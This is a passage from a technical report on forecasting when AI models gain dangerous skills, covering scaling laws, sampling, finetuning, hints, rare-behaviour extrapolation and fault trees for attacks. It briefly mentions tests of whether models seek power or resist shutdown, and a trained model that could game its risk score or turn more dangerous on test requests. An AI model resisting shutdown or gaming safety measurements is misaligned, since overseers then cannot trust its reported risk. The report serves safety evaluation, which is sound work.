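This worked for 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%. On some of the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved (inverse scaling). On others, scores changed direction (nonmonotonic), improved with a lot of scatter (noisy), or showed no clear relation to loss (trendless). On the rest, scores stayed low and then climbed steeply (breakthrough).

The 39% probably understates how much a forecaster could predict. A breakthrough test counts against the simple law even though a sigmoid describes it well, and Bhagia and colleagues fitted sigmoids with some success. Lourie and colleagues' objection is that a sigmoid is difficult to extrapolate, which is true when all the data come from its flat part. Some of the trendless tests may also have been too hard for every model in the set. But dangerous skills are often too hard for small models as well, so the full set of 46 is a fairer guide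 to harm forecasting than the 17 easier tests. (Researchers disagree about whether breakthroughs are real jumps in ability or a product of how tests are scored.)

Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly minor choices could change the relation between loss and scores. To compare models trained on different texts, researchers must measure their loss on a common text. On HellaSwag, models trained on the text collection C4 followed the same curve as models trained on another collection, RedPajama, when the common text was C4, but the C4 models looked much better when it was code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when the common text was C4, and the C4 models looked better when it was code.

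Two research groups can get different trends even when they use the same training text and the same test. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two groups had both used, though the groups differed in model architecture, prompts and sometimes the number of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one group's results and followed a clean scaling law in the other's. BoolQ scores showed no trend in one group's results because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. MMLU scores rose in both, but with different shapes and amounts of noise. A developer therefore has to check the trend on its own models, in the test format it will use, rather than rely on a curve fitted to another group's models.

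Lourie and colleagues allow that better techniques could make such laws more reliable. One possibility is to tune the small models more thoroughly, since they are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a loss formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 256, the formula was accurate. However, small differences between samples of training runs produced very different estimates of E, so forecasts for still larger models diverged.

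Better tuning improves the forecast of loss, but this helps only if loss determines ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that it does as long as the training data stay the same, and warns that the relationship no longer holds when the data change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a contrary finding, that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tests. A developer can easily check whether loss determines ability in its own smaller models by plotting their test scores against their loss.

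### Learning the curve from past training runs

If no single formula fits every test, a forecaster can train a neural network to recognise the different patterns. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, did this with 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes, 24 training datasets and 66 tests. Their network predicts a model's later test scores from its scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

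The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid curves fitted separately to each test, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. The sigmoids' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. About 90% of the network's improvement came from learning how scores develop over time, and the rest from the token probabilities. The network also gives a range with each forecast, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time.

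However, the network needs data from the first 20% of the large model's training run to predict the rest, so it can't replace a forecast made before training. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, where the model picks from given answers, and note that results may differ on tasks where the model has to write something. The network is better suited to a check partway through training. A developer could compare the updated forecast with the original and, if a dangerous skill seems to be developing earlier than expected, tighten security before the run ends.

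### What a ladder can show about a harm

For a harm forecast, the main advantage of a ladder is that the developer controls the recipe. The developer can write a test for one step in the fault tree, run it on every model in the ladder and fit a curve for that step. If all the steps use the same general measure of loss, the developer can run the tree at each plausible loss instead of each plausible θ. But using one general measure may make the forecasts for individual steps less accurate. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the loss on test answers with the loss on general web text, their forecasts got worse on five of the eight tests.

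Many steps toward harm require a model to produce something, such as a working program, and forecasts for tasks like this seem to work only over a limited range of computation. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematics problems with Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On school-level problems, fits based on training computation reliably predicted the performance of the model trained with the most computation only if they included a model trained with at least about a hundredth as much. OpenAI had successfully predicted performance across a thousandfold gap in computation, but on problems that its small models sometimes solved.

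The number of attempts also changes the curve. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the pass rate improved faster with training computation, and a reliable forecast needed a model within a factor of about 30 of the target. An attacker who can check the results may well try many times, so a developer should test the smaller models with as many attempts as a real attacker could make. Every model should also have the same tools, because if only the largest can use a piece of hacking software, testing the smaller ones can't show how much it helps. If every smaller model fails every time, there is no curve to fit, although researchers have tried to get a signal from such models by finetuning them on the task or, as in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), by giving them hints.

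Ladders are less developed for reinforcement learning, which comes after the text-prediction stage known as pretraining. Gadre and colleagues did not study this later training, and it has grown quickly since. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold increase in its computation between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. They propose a sigmoid-like law for the pass rate R:

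R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 hours of processor time in a run on mathematics problems to accurately predict the pass rate at 100,000 hours.

That is only a doubling within a single run, whereas pretraining forecasts have covered factors of hundreds or thousands. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forecasts up to twice the computation were highly reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning, which are closer to the skills a cyberattack needs. The ceiling also depends on details of the method. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a forecast from a ladder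 trained without that change would have been too low.

A pretraining ladder may still help predict how the finished model will perform. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters on records of chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. But on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen before. A near-zero pass rate after pretraining is therefore poor evidence that the finished model will be safe. Chess puzzles have answers that a computer can easily check, and it is unclear how well pretraining loss would predict success at a long attack on a real network.

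Outsiders can rarely make these forecasts for a leading model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training computation, citing competition and safety. Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because it was the only public model family they knew of with enough sizes, enough checkpoints and a known amount of training text for each. They found that other families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, lacked either the checkpoints or the figures for training text. To check a developer's forecast, a regulator would need the smaller models' test scores, the large model's planned size and data, and proof that the developer recorded its prediction in advance.

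## Getting a signal from models that almost always fail

If every model in a training ladder scores near zero on a step, the developer has almost no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gives an extreme example using Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A sigmoid fitted to the results of the two smallest models predicted close to 100% accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. The two small models scored so near zero that their results hardly constrained the curve.

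A developer can learn more from weak models by running them many more times, training them on the task, or giving them part of the answer. A different kind of forecast keeps the model fixed and extrapolates from a few uses to many.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024), Hu, Liu and colleagues introduced PassUntil, a procedure for measuring very low success rates. The tester draws answers from the model one at a time, checks each one, and stops when r of them have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and gave up on a problem after about 100,000 attempts. Easy problems take only a few attempts, so most of the attempts go to the hard ones.

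With r this small, the estimate r/K is noisy and too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large value. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, r/K averages about nine times that rate when r = 1 and twice that rate when r = 2. This bias matters less for comparing models than for estimating a probability in a fault tree. When r is at least 2, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is correct on average.

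To extrapolate, they use the formula

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. The reasoning starts from single tokens. A model has to produce every token of a correct answer, so its chance of success is the product of the token probabilities, and each of those is e^(−loss). If the loss on every token shrinks toward zero as the same power of N, the product takes this form. Plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln N then gives a straight line. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 was similar, but PassUntil makes it possible to fit the line to success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

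Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the performance of the largest model in each series from the smaller ones. For the first series, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% on the HumanEval programming problems. The actual rate was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%, the smallest of their four predictions. For the second series, the predictions were too high by 3% on HumanEval, 2% on questions about dates, and 19% on guessing films from emoji. The largest model used in each fit had 1.5 billion parameters, so the predicted models were only 1.6 times larger and used about 2.6 times the computation.

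On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, improvement sped up as models grew instead of following a straight line, so extending the small models' trend would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the trend. Each task had only 20 questions.

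Tasks with several steps would not produce this acceleration if each step follows the formula. The combined curve would bend the other way, because progress slows to the pace of the hardest step. Hu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several internal mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which starts out weak but improves faster eventually dominates. Their evidence for this is only that a two-mechanism curve fits the data better. The earlier OR-gate example had the same structure, with a rare but steep route becoming the main one. If the explanation is right, even precise measurements of small models could miss a mechanism that dominates later.

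PassUntil also needs an automatic check for each answer and a task that random guessing can't pass. On four-option questions, models score 25% by guessing, which hides the small improvements PassUntil is meant to detect. Long tasks are also expensive to run. *Hinted Scaling Laws* estimates that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. The small models in a ladder would cost far less to run, but they would probably need the most attempts.

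### Training weaker models on the task

Finetuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can make a skill appear in models otherwise too weak to show it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to predict the emergence point, the training loss at which a model first does better than chance. They finetuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of its training, on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker copies rose above chance.

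They fitted all the results together with what they call an emergence law:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

L is the model's loss before finetuning and D is the number of finetuning examples. The score stays at B until the loss falls below the emergence point E(D), and then rises at a rate set by A. The forecast of the score without finetuning uses a D equal to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt for the test.

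The tests were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). No 3-billion-parameter copy clearly beat chance on any of them, but models with 7 and 13 billion parameters did before the end of training. On all four tests, the forecast emergence point was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual one. Snell and colleagues then removed the strongest copies from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts still succeeded with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though another based on weaker copies had succeeded.

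A tolerance of 0.1 nats can cover a large difference in model size. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, Snell and colleagues equate a gap of about 0.15 nats with an increase from 70 billion to 325 billion parameters. The forecast was for APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which even the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded only 0.16% of the time. They predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model trained on the same data to test the prediction.

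The emergence law predicts where scores start to rise, but it was not designed to predict how fast they climb afterward. This works for a very steep step in a fault tree, because the step's average probability is close to the chance that the new model passes the threshold. To estimate that chance, a forecaster can combine the method's probability distribution for the emergence point with the distribution for the new model's loss. For a gradual step, the forecaster also needs to estimate how steep it is.

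Snell and colleagues note that their best result falls far short of the thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI achieved for a skill its small models already had. They also don't know why finetuning moves the emergence point, and they suspect it may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents do.

Attackers can finetune a model themselves if its developer publishes the parameters or a thief copies them. For harms caused this way, the right p(θ) is the success rate after finetuning, and extrapolating back to an ordinary prompt would make the estimate too low.

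### Giving part of the answer

Hints make a task easier without changing the model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* uses three kinds. The tester can put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt (truncation), show the whole solution with some words hidden (masking), or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token (logit mixing). A number H sets the strength of each hint, and H = 0 gives the original test.

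Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The paper fits both effects with a floored sigmoid:

accuracy = max(F, A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). C is the base-10 logarithm of the training computation or the number of parameters. A₀ and A₁ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and F is a floor at which accuracy stays until the sigmoid rises above it. Inside the sigmoid, one unit of H is worth β₂/β₁ units of C. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at every hint level, then enters the large model's C with H = 0.

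The clearest test used Delphi, a public training ladder, on GSM8K. Without hints, models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs (arithmetic operations) scored no more than about 2%. When half the words of the solution were visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOPs scored above 7%. Using logit mixing and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, the formula predicted the accuracy of a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs, a thousand times more, to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%.

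An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low. The direction of this error seems to depend on which models are included in the fit. In another comparison, which used only the three smallest models, the ordinary forecast was too high, according to the paper. Both errors are plausible when scores barely differ between models.

Across Delphi and several families of finished models, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. An average of the truncation and masking forecasts was more accurate than the ordinary sigmoid in 17 of 19 comparisons. For the Qwen2.5 model that the ordinary sigmoid had forecast to reach nearly 100% accuracy, this average was off by 3 points.

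A hint has to help a more capable model more than a less capable one. *Hinted Scaling Laws* describes a hint that fails this test because it just supplies the correct final answer with probability H. Two models that never succeed on their own then get the same score at every H, even if one is much closer to succeeding, so the hinted scores add no information. Worked solutions avoid this problem only if the model can use them. With truncation, Delphi models below 10^22 FLOPs scored at most 12% even when the prompt contained all of the solution except the final answer. In forecasts across more than a tenfold increase in computation, masking gave figures well below the true accuracy and truncation gave figures well above it, so their average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled.

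Random differences between training runs also make forecasts less accurate. The logit-mixing forecasts for Delphi had a mean error of 3.3 points with several runs at most scales, but 10.2 points with one run per scale. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) cites evidence that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely depending on their random starting values. The share that succeeds grows with model size. For such a task, even a perfect scaling law could only give the probability that the next training run will produce a capable model.

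The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, on the grounds that forecasting them is trivial. These families matter for a harm forecast because a developer needs to know how often the method would predict a dangerous skill that never appears. Such a false alarm could delay a harmless model.

### Hints for tasks with many steps

Models that have only been pretrained often can't operate the tools a long task requires, so they may never succeed even in a huge number of attempts. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, address this problem for software repair. They take a record of a stronger model's successful attempt and rerun the tests after each code change to find the decisive step, the first change after which the program passes. They then start the weaker model just before that step and let it try to finish.

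With 16 attempts from that position, the success rates of ten pretrained models ranked them almost exactly as their SWE-bench Verified scores did after further training (a rank correlation of 0.988). The test ranked existing models and did not forecast results for a larger one, though it could also score the models in a training ladder.

Starting a model partway through a task suits a fault tree, because calculating an AND gate requires the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the ransom example, testers could place a model inside a practice network and measure how often it reaches the main servers, even if it could never have broken in. They would have to vary the starting position, since a stronger model may leave the network in a more favourable state than the tested model would.

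A developer may also be able to look inside a model for early signs of a skill. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied 30 small language models with identical settings as they learned to continue repeated patterns. A component that attends to the previous token formed before this ability appeared. The component's timing predicted when each model would gain the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of about 15% of the training run. The method works only for abilities with a known internal precursor, and the warning comes after the developer has committed to the run.

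### From a small test to a large number of uses

All the forecasts so far use weaker models to predict stronger ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the model the same and forecast what happens when people use it far more often than testers did. A model might refuse all 1,000 harmful requests in a test and still comply with one of the billions it receives after release.

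They begin by estimating, for each test request, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far below 1% and still differ from request to request. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of distribution, the highest score to expect among n requests grows in a straight line with ln n:

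ψ(n) = u + v × ln n

They fit u and v to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Along this line, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more such reductions give about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

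Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

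Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings. A smaller test sampled answers and counted them as harmful if they contained a keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, though such answers may not match what a model actually does.

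In all the experiments, the test requests and the later requests came from the same source, and there were at most a thousand times more later requests than test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who put it to new purposes, and a straight line fitted to ordinary requests can't predict a new kind of attack.

An attacker may also repeat the same request, and only one attempt has to succeed. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance of at least one success in k attempts across a whole set of problems, using relatively few samples. The method fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the spread of success rates across problems, and it samples the hardest problems more. With 10,000 samples in total, its estimates were closer than those of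 earlier methods to results based on 10,000 samples for every problem.

This method does not account for attackers who learn from each failure. It also assumes that no problem has a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast approaches 100% as the number of attempts, k, grows, even for a step the model cannot do at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the rate of harmful outputs for a single request with fewer samples. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrects for the difference, and can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

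### Training a model so that the forecast holds

Jones's method can fail badly when the test lacks a rare kind of request that users later send. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user requests marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

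Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into several parts. One is random noise from the choice of test requests, which no training can remove. The others depend on the model, and include any bend in the line of high scores and any rare group of requests that scores far above the rest. A better formula won't help if the common requests carry no information about the rare group, so they change the model instead.

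Forecastability training repeatedly splits a large collection of requests into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. It forecasts the highest risk scores in the larger set from the small one, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. A model could also reduce that error by becoming more dangerous on the requests in the small set. In one trial without protection against this, the highest probability of an unwanted answer rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only changes that would lower a request's risk score.

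One test of the training used a game in which a small language model must not reveal a password. The training cut the squared error of forecasts for new passwords by a factor of about 60, whereas ordinary safety training and a statistical correction of the forecast each cut it by a factor of less than 6. The model's highest probability of revealing the password also fell greatly, about as much as with ordinary safety training. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the training cut the error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to do better at the maze cut it by a factor of 15. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error on the toxic requests by a factor of 3.2.

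Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, and their new test sets contained only the kinds of request used in training. A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked whether the model had learned to reveal the password later. In 8,064 longer replies, the trained model never revealed it, while the original had done so 388 times. A developer would need a similar check that is not used in training.

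### Combining the number of uses with model generations

The rare-behaviour forecasts start from measurements of a finished model. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet has to extrapolate over model generations as well as uses. The formulas from PassUntil and from Jones and colleagues fit together naturally, because each makes −ln p a power law, one in the number of parameters N and the other in the number of requests n. The simplest combination is

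p(N, n) = e^(−c × N^(−α) × n^(−β))

To continue the earlier example, suppose the next model's size reduces −ln p by a quarter. The worst of 100,000 requests would then have a success probability of 4.6% instead of 1.7%. This formula is untested, and it assumes that β, the rate at which risk grows with use, is the same for models of every size. It would be safer to fit Jones's line separately for each model in a ladder and extrapolate the trends in its level and slope to the new model. The resulting line could then be extended to the expected number of uses.

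Earlier work has combined repeated attempts with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted scaling laws for success within many attempts at mathematics problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tried treating extra attempts as a kind of hint, with each doubling of the attempts counted as one unit of H. This was generally more accurate than the ordinary sigmoid but less accurate than giving the model partial solutions.

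Forecasting is harder for harmful requests because a model's answer depends on its willingness as well as its ability. A larger model may know more about making a poison and also refuse more reliably, so p could fall with scale and then jump if the developer changed the safety training. It would be better to treat refusal and ability as separate basic events. The ladder can supply the probability that the model's help would work, but the probability of getting that help has to come from models with safety training like the new one's.

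### What dangerous tasks allow

The methods need materials that may be unavailable for a dangerous task. Hinting requires a correct worked solution for every problem. A practice network built for security tests has a known way in, so its designers can write one. A complete solution for a biological weapon might not exist, and writing one would create instructions that the developer wants to keep out of circulation. Logit mixing also needs a stronger model that can do the task once it has the solution, and such a model may not exist for a skill at the frontier.

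Finetuning requires many examples of the dangerous task and produces models that are better at it. The developer then has to protect the examples and the models from theft, including small models that would otherwise have needed little security. Sampling requires neither example solutions nor extra training, but the answers have to be checked. A computer can check whether a program exploited a software flaw, but checking whether a laboratory procedure works takes people, materials and time, so testing thousands of attempts is infeasible.

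Testers can use harmless substitutes, such as a safe organism in place of a pathogen or a password in place of secret instructions. These provide a measurable curve, but its midpoint may differ from that of the real step. *Hinted Scaling Laws* did not test hints on safety evaluations, so the thousandfold result for school mathematics is only indirect evidence that the method would work for a cyberattack.

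Computer intrusion currently seems best suited to this kind of testing. Testers can reset a practice network to the same state, check success automatically, and start models at several points along a known attack. They could run such a test on several models at each scale and use every curve that fits the results in the fault tree. For a step with no safe solution and no easy way to check success, they have only the upper limit on the success rate that a run of failures provides and a wide range of possible midpoints for the curve.

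## Whether sudden jumps in ability are real, and what they mean for harm estimates

A long run of failures gives little reassurance if the next model could suddenly succeed. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often models gain abilities this way. A jump in test results can come from how testers score success, how a model learns, or a new training method the developer adopted between models, and each cause calls for a different forecast.

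### The case for sudden jumps, and the reply

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Scores on tasks that test such an ability stay near chance as training computation grows, then rise well above chance. Lourie and colleagues later called this pattern breakthrough. On a set of small arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

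A model's failure at a task could be a poor guide to whether a larger model will fail. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the architectural change they had suggested, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count 137 abilities in the catalogue that Wei and colleagues compiled.

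Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring can create the jump. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

As models grow, the probability p of getting each token right rises smoothly, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The chance of an answer with no wrong tokens stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

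They tested this on four GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With exact matching, accuracy seemed to jump for the longer answers. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance on exact matching. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scores, exact matching and multiple-choice grading, which both give full marks or nothing.

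This is good evidence that scoring produces many of the jumps, though not that it produces all of them. The two largest of the four models Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a smooth line through the results could hide an abrupt change between those sizes. They accept that tokens are not really independent, and they do not rule out real emergence. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed flat. They still considered the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to pick a label. Berti and colleagues object to counting wrong tokens in arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 is one token away from the correct 9724 but off by 7,000.

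### Why multiple-choice scores stay hard to predict

Partial credit does not always make a score predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces each step in calculating a multiple-choice score. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer closely tracked training computation for about 90% of the questions. Comparing that probability with those of the wrong options lowered the share to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered it further.

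Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. A model that assigns 40% probability to the correct answer gets the question right if it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but gets it wrong if it puts all 60% on one of them. Shifts in probability among the wrong options do not average out over many questions. Using the Brier score, which gives partial credit by measuring the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, did not restore predictability. Few steps toward harm are multiple-choice questions, so the finding matters mostly for forecasts that use such tests as evidence. The same difficulty may arise when an agent chooses between a good command and a plausible bad one.

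An average score can also hide a coming rise. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, scores fell with scale before they rose, giving a U-shaped curve. For example, small models tended to overlook the negation in a hard question about which way heat *doesn't* flow. On the easiest questions, scores rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled at first, so the overall score stayed flat. It began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their second rise.

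Wu and Lo used this to build a forecast by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the rise, then averaging the two curves and converting the result to accuracy. Their method predicted the rise on MMLU, while an ordinary sigmoid did not. However, they located the start of the rise by hand, which they could do only because it had already happened, and they chose the shapes of their curves to suit the pattern they had seen. A developer could still plot results by difficulty. If the easy and hard questions showed opposite trends beneath a flat average, that would be a reason not to assume the average will stay flat.

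### A step with 20 sub-steps

A fault tree uses the probability that a step succeeds, and partly completing a harmful step often achieves nothing. An attacker who completes 18 of the 20 operations needed to take over a server has failed to take it over. Even if the way tests are scored explained every jump in their results, the probability used in the tree could still rise steeply.

Suppose all 20 sub-steps have to succeed, each independently with probability p, so that the whole step succeeds with probability p²⁰. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a related formula for the number of sub-steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

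H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per sub-step | Expected successes out of 20 | Chance that all 20 succeed | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1.2% | 3 sub-steps |
| 90% | 18 | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 19 | 36% | 14 |
| 97% | 19.4 | 54% | 23 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% | 69 |

Improving the success rate on each sub-step from 90% to 97% raises the partial-credit score by only 8% but makes the whole step 4.5 times as likely to succeed.

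If p follows a sigmoid in θ with a steepness of 2, the whole step reaches 50% about 1.7 units later than a single sub-step does, or three years later at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate. The whole step climbs from 10% to 90% over 1.6 units, compared with 2.2 for a single sub-step. Requiring every sub-step to succeed therefore delays the rise a great deal and steepens it somewhat. At the start of those three years, the model gets half of the sub-steps right but would complete all 20 only about once in a million attempts.

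The smooth measure helps here. If p is 80%, a model has a 56% chance of failing all of 50 complete attempts, which, as before, would rule out only success rates above about 6%. If testers instead try each of the 20 sub-steps 50 times, they get 1,000 results and can estimate p to within about 1.3 percentage points, which puts the success rate for the whole step between roughly 0.8% and 1.6%. They can also plot p for several models, extend the trend to the next one, and only then raise the predicted p to the 20th power.

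Combining the sub-step success rates into one for the whole step magnifies any error in the trend. If a step has 20 sub-steps, each with a forecast success rate of 95%, give or take 2 points, the chance of completing the whole step is between 23% and 54%. Testers also need to keep the results for each sub-step separate. If 19 sub-steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 15% of the time, the average is almost 95%, which would suggest a 34% chance of completing the whole step. The real chance is 12%, and further progress depends almost entirely on the hard sub-step.

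### Retries and errors that cluster

An attacker who fails may be able to try again. If a step has 20 sub-steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, one attempt at the whole step has a 12% chance of success, and ten independent attempts have a 73% chance of at least one success. Repeating only the failed sub-step is more efficient. If the model detects each failure and gets one more try, success per sub-step rises to 1 − 0.1² = 99%, and the whole step succeeds 82% of the time. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as those that set off an alarm. If five of the 20 sub-steps allow no second try, the whole step succeeds 51% of the time, which is still over four times the rate without retries. Retries therefore shift the steep rise in whole-step success to less capable models.

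Errors may also cluster instead of being independent. Suppose half of all targets are easy, with 99% success per sub-step, and the other half are hard, with 81%. The average is still 90%, but one attempt at a random target succeeds 42% of the time instead of 12%, because more of the errors fall in attempts that would have failed anyway. Retries help less, because a hard target is just as hard on the next attempt. Ten attempts at the same target succeed at least once 57% of the time, compared with 73% when errors are independent.

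Sinha and colleagues found that one error can also lead to another. They asked models to keep a running total of numbers from a list, and gave them the plan and all the necessary information. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time, but when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Planting wrong answers earlier in the conversation made later mistakes more likely. Larger models were affected too, but models trained to reason before answering were not. Accuracy also declined over long conversations that contained no mistakes.

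When a single mistake would ruin a step of an attack, testers should measure the model's success rate on each sub-step after a history of realistic length in which the earlier sub-steps were done correctly. Histories with errors would make the estimated chance of success too low, because the attack would already have failed in those cases. Very short histories would make it too high.

### Abrupt changes in what a model has learned

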